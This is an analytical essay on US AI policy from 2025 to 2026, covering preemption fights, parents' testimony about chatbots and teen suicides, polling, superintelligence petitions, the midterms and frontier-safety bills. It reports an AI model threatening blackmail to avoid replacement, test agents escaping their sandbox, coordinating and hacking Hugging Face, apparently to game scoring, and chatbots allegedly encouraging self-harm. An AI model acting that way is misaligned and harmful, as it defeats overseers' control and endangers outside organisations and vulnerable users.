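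Frontier AI risk was part of the public argument over the moratorium, although the senators who decided the outcome mostly talked about other things. Dario Amodei wrote in *The New York Times* on 5 June that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt". He began with a test in which one of Anthropic's models had threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and he proposed a federal law requiring developers to publish their safety policies. Groups that wanted rules for frontier AI also lobbied against the moratorium, which would have prevented California and New York from enforcing the laws they passed later that year. Greene's worry about AI's future abilities was similar to theirs.

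It is hard to say how much the letters mattered. Blackburn had said in May that Congress could not impose a moratorium until it had passed protections of its own, so the governors' letter in June did not give her the idea. The letter may have made it easier for her to leave the deal and for other Republicans to follow. The attorneys general and legislators had an advantage over the scientists who signed the 2023 letters, because they were defending laws already in force, could name the people those laws protected, and needed senators only to delete a paragraph.

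### Later attempts at preemption

In November 2025 House leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to object, as did hundreds of state legislators. Republicans were still divided, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the measure would not go into the bill.

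Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

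The White House published its recommendations for that law in March 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed one by October. The order may have discouraged some states from legislating, but others have continued, including Illinois in July 2026, so the order did not have the effect the moratorium would have had.

### The parents' testimony

On 16 September 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, at which three parents testified. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in California in April 2025. Raine said that his son first used ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and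 that it then encouraged him to end his life. A mother from Texas, who testified anonymously, said her son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI and now needed residential care.

The parents testified about events that had already happened, not a future danger. They had found records of their children's conversations with chatbots and could describe how the chatbots had replied when the children were in distress. The records do not settle whether the chatbots caused the deaths, and OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. Experts from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, testified that other families were also at risk.

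Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024, and in May 2025 a federal judge refused the company's request to dismiss the case. Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI on 26 August. Reuters had reported on 14 August that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Hawley announced an investigation of Meta the next day, a month before the hearing.

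| Date | Event | Before or after the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | State senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 in California | Before |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month | Before |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots | Before |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces a plan to estimate users' ages | Same day, hours before |
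| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | After |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 243 | After |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduce the GUARD Act | After |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s | After |

The FTC's inquiry began five days before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have caused it. The press reports and lawsuits are better explanations. The FTC demanded information from the companies but did not accuse them of breaking the law. The Raines' lawsuit was the main reason for OpenAI's parental controls, since the company promised them a week after the family sued. OpenAI may have timed its announcement about users' ages to precede the parents' testimony, but that would show only that the hearing affected the date.

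California's legislature had also passed SB 243 before Garcia testified in Washington. Padilla had introduced the bill after Setzer's death, and Garcia had campaigned for it. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, and to take steps to prevent sexual content for users they know to be children. Companies must also remind these users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York had already adopted a narrower law on companion chatbots in May 2025.

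The GUARD Act has a stronger link to the hearing. Hawley heard the parents testify six weeks before he introduced the bill, and some of them joined him at the announcement. But he was already interested in the issue before the hearing, as his August investigation shows. The bill would ban AI companions for children, make companies check every user's age and create criminal penalties for chatbots that encourage suicide or sexual conduct by children. Congress did not pass it in 2025 and does not appear to have done so since.

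Character.AI made the largest concession. Its leaders announced that from 25 November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The GUARD Act was introduced the day before the announcement, too late to have prompted the decision by itself, though the company could have known that a bill was coming. The company had also faced Garcia's lawsuit for a year. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

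### Why these harms got a quicker response

People tend to help one identified person more readily than a large number of strangers. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who read about one hungry girl donated about twice as much to a charity as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. The scientists who signed the extinction statement were warning about a danger to everyone on Earth, but they had no individual victim to introduce to senators.

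The parents could also sue. A court could order a company to pay damages and hand over internal documents, so Character.AI and OpenAI had financial reasons to act before Congress did. People who fear a future catastrophe, however, usually have no injury that a court can compensate.

The remedies were narrower too. OpenAI could add parental controls and still develop more powerful models, and Character.AI could exclude children and keep its adult customers. Neither change would have seemed open to the common argument against stopping frontier development, that it would let China win the AI race.

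The day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that the bill would in effect ban children from using many AI products. Bereaved parents had supported both bills, but their support did not persuade him to sign the broader one.

California's record also complicates the comparison. Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier AI, two weeks before SB 243, and legislators had introduced both bills that January. But SB 53 was fairly narrow, and he signed it only after vetoing a stronger bill.

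In Washington the contrast is smaller still. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing frontier models on 29 September and the GUARD Act a month later, and neither appears to have become law. The parents got faster action from companies and a state legislature than from Congress. Still, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for children 20 months after Setzer died, and people who warn about extinction want governments to act before there are any victims.

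Concern for children affected the argument over preemption. In December, Trump told his advisers that the federal law they drafted should not override otherwise lawful state protections for children. He did not ask them to make an exception for state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

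## Public opinion, the 2026 incidents and the midterm elections

By the summer of 2023 about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and three years later the proportion was the same. In July 2026 AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and over the next few months leading developers suspended some of their training. AI and data centres then became issues in the November elections, in which Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress. As of early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on a bill about frontier AI safety.

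### Concern rose early and then levelled off

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
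| November 2021 (slightly different wording) | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change came in the first half of 2023. Pew ran its December 2022 survey two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the next survey, the public had seen both open letters, Altman's first Senate hearing and months of news about chatbots, but the data can't show how much each contributed. Nothing that campaigners or companies did in the following three years moved the figure by more than two points. The 2026 survey ended on 28 June, about two weeks before the attack by OpenAI's agents, so it can't show the attack's effect.

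Answers to other repeated questions did change. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In 2026 nearly four in ten said more harm, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, though attitudes had improved in the two years before that. The shift was largest among adults under 30, of whom 30% saw more harm than good in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

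Quinnipiac University (2026) asks a similar question about people's "day-to-day life" but does not offer "equal amounts" as an answer, which probably explains much of the gap between its figure and Gallup's. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. That 55% was about 11 points higher than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News found 63% extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years before.

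These results are compatible with Pew's flat trend, because someone who was fairly worried in 2023 and is very worried now would give Pew the same answer both times. The share who told Pew they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years also rose, from 64% in 2024 to 71% now.

It is hard to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed people further. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% were not sure. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in late September, 64% told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that AI was developing "too fast", and 27% thought the pace was about right. The shares who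 thought AI was moving too fast are nearly identical, but hardly anyone in the second poll was recorded as unsure, so the comparison doesn't rule out a change.

Pollsters also disagree about which age group is most worried. In the September poll, 70% of people under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) had put concern at 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those 65 and over. The institute surveyed only likely voters and asked a different question, but those differences hardly seem enough to reverse the pattern, and a campaign should be wary of basing its strategy on either result.

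### What people agree to when asked

Large majorities of Americans support rules for AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Early in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done enough to regulate AI, and 65% said "too little", as did 53% of Republicans.

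Respondents give up nothing by saying they want AI rules, and they agree less once a pollster asks for details. Eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, but 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 67% lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI well, The Next Web (2026) reports. A senator can therefore agree with the 80% who want rules and still find a popular reason to vote against any given bill.

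Polls that campaigns commission need more care still, because the campaign chooses the questions and may decide not to publish an inconvenient answer. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation and also polled Californians about SB 1047, has been commissioning national polls since 2023. That July, YouGov asked 1,001 voters for the institute whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up, and slowing down won by 72% to 8% (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). In September 2023, 63% of another sample of 1,118 said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*

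The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute published both results, but a campaigner for a pause could accurately cite 63% support for a ban, and an industry lobbyist could accurately cite 21%.

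An independent poll found something similar to the second result. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted AI to slow down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Congress has not explained how a country could slow down and still stay ahead of China.

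*What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Verasight of 2,840 registered voters checked against voter files, found more support for regulation among those who vote than among those who don't. But voters choose between candidates who differ on many other issues, and until 2026 few candidates had been forced to talk about AI.

### A call for a ban and a letter from inside the companies

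On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controlled, and strong public support for building it.

Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, also signed this statement, and this time Geoffrey Hinton joined them. The signatories spanned a much wider political range than before. They included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one.

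The three company heads had the same reason not to sign as in March 2023, since the demand would have restricted their own work. It was better designed than the six-month pause because it had no expiry date for critics to attack and did not affect existing products. But the signatories did not explain who would judge whether scientists agreed or how anyone would measure public support, and the polls suggest that the wording of the question could determine the result.

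No government has adopted the ban. The closest response in Congress was a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar eleven months later. The unusual alliance has lasted. Bannon and Sanders both spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Public letters signed by staff in 2024 had been about whistleblowing and a single Californian bill, but this one's title referred to the speed of AI development. In September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman said he agreed with the phrase. Neither had signed the 2023 pause letter. The shared wording suggests that the employees' concern had reached their bosses, though the phrase may already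 have been common inside the companies. The Hugging Face attack, also in July, gave the executives a more pressing reason to talk about slowing down.

### The break-in and the pauses that followed

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. The agents got out of the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Pointer reports that OpenAI acknowledged this later that month.

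METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mostly been trying to work out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Pointer mentions other breaches, including some at government agencies.

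OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training for several weeks. After further incidents in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

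These pauses fell well short of the one demanded in the 2023 letter. They were shorter or open-ended, covered only some of the work, and began and ended when each company chose. Still, they did interrupt frontier training, which no open letter or protest had achieved, and the companies attributed them to their own models' actions.

### An accord in place of a law

According to Roll Call, Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in mid-September, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought the companies could "self-police" and warned that the country would lose its lead over China under a moratorium. Thom Tillis, the Republican who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, rejected the word "hoax", but he also wanted regulation to start with industry.

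On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The six companies agreed that internal and external auditors would assess safety. The accord is voluntary, so no agency can fine a company for ignoring it. AP notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

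External auditors would improve on the promises President Biden obtained in July 2023, which did not specify who would check on the companies. Otherwise, the White House had largely repeated its earlier approach by asking the largest developers for voluntary commitments, but this time no executive order was coming to make some of them mandatory.

### Incidents and letters compared

Scientists had been warning since 2023 that AI systems might slip out of their developers' control, and the break-in gave legislators an example. It was harder to dismiss than an open letter because it had already happened, the company responsible had admitted it, and politicians did not have to choose between rival experts to believe it.

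Some official responses addressed the incidents directly, whereas officials mostly just quoted the extinction statement. Democratic committee leaders in the House asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, and another that would have NIST write security standards for those agents.

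But the two main bills on frontier safety are older than the attack. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced theirs in September 2025, and the FRONTIER Act dates from June 2026, a month before the attack became public. The incidents may have won these bills more attention, but they did not change Trump's view of binding rules. In the terms of the Multiple Streams Framework, there was now a striking problem and several worked-out solutions, but the political climate in the White House and the Republican leadership was still unfavorable. The incidents moved companies further than the letters had and gave legislators more specific problems to write bills about, but they did not produce a binding federal rule.

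### The bills in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Act would require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, assess their models continually, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Neither Biden's order nor California's SB 53 included such a power. The power would apply before a model reached the public, when agents like OpenAI's may already be dangerous.

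In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among Democrats and safety campaigners. Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, so Trahan may have to choose between a stronger bill and a Republican partner.

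Sanders and Casar went much further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. The sponsors define superintelligence partly by what a system can do, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without permission (which OpenAI's agents had already done) and continuing to run when someone tries to shut it down. The ban's scope would therefore depend heavily on whether a model had to meet one of these criteria or all of them.

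The bill makes the same main demand as the October 2025 statement, and no federal legislator has come closer to proposing the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. According to AP, Sanders told the Senate in December that many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say AI is beyond our control. He was relying on the scientists' warnings, but he introduced the bill two months after the Hugging Face attack, and either the warnings or the attack could have prompted it. That same week, a new group called Irreplaceable began an advertising campaign for a halt to frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

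Other legislators have proposed requiring a "kill switch" for powerful models, or plan to restrict recursive self-improvement. In September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect any AI measure to be ready for a vote. The Senate came closest on 9 November, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and energy. The bill would direct regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, but it did not address model safety. It still needed a final vote.

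### What the midterm voters decided

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. The evidence is weaker than it looks for Lau and colleagues' claim that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate to deal with AI.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring describe the same 56% as referring to "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, the result does not separate voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction. Voters can also call many issues major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres mattered to over half of voters but were not the most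 crucial issue. In its main analysis of the result, CBS News (2026) emphasised the economy, the cost of living and dissatisfaction with Trump.

Two networks of political committees, which can raise unlimited sums, took opposing sides on regulation, so spending by AI interests does not settle the question either. Leading the Future, which received money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported light federal rules. Public First, which received money from Anthropic, supported stricter ones.

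| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The group backed many candidates in safe seats, which inflates its success rate. It also designed its advertisements to discuss popular subjects such as the economy and immigration, sometimes without mentioning AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Votes won by an advertisement about immigration do not show what those voters think about frontier models.

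The clearest contest over AI was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, but he lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. In November Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

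### Data centres are a different issue

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which went in favour of new limits or requirements. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave 45 the morning after the vote, when some places had not reported. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) gave 47, with two undecided. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a tally by the election website Ballotpedia of at least 50 over the whole year, with 46 of the 47 decided by then favouring limits. The counts differ partly because they cover different dates, and part of the difference may come from towns such as Wilmington, Ohio, where residents voted on four separate zoning changes, but in all of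 them the limits won almost everywhere.

Few of these measures concerned what happens inside a data centre. The most common type capped a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 megawatts, and others imposed a 180-day delay or required more public consultation. A company that lost a site in Ohio could train the same model elsewhere.

People's reasons for opposing data centres are mostly local too. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having a data centre built in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). That last group included people who wanted better regulation of AI in general, which is very different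 from fearing extinction.

Opposition to data centres overlaps with concern about AI. CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good are more likely to oppose a local data centre. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when voters could choose standards instead, which suggests that they did not care only about water and electricity. Some people may be voting against data centres because they have had no chance to vote on AI. William Lawrence, a Democrat elected to the House from Michigan, campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development.

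Anger over data centres has made politicians afraid of seeming too close to the industry, which gives campaigners worried about frontier AI an opportunity. But politicians can satisfy that anger without regulating the models, by making companies pay for their own power, as the bill that the Senate advanced in November partly tries to do.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January 2027 Democrats will control committees in both chambers and can use them to summon company heads and demand documents. Hearings are the easiest action for them to take, as they were in 2023.

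Passing a law will be much harder. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans to get past a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 House members. That means at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans, even if no Democrat defects. The National Law Review expects supporters to try attaching AI measures to must-pass bills, such as the annual defence bill.

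Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some want NIST to write safety standards, while others want licences or a federal charter like the one for banks. They have not agreed on whether a new committee should take charge of AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one in the House because they would lose part of their jurisdiction. The same division of responsibility among committees held up licensing in 2023.

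Owen Daniels, a policy analyst at Georgetown University, told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026. The framework asks Congress to protect children, restrain electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. AP's list of its aims does not include catastrophic risk from frontier models, the subject of almost every open letter since 2023, so the compromise Trump is most likely to sign could leave that risk out.
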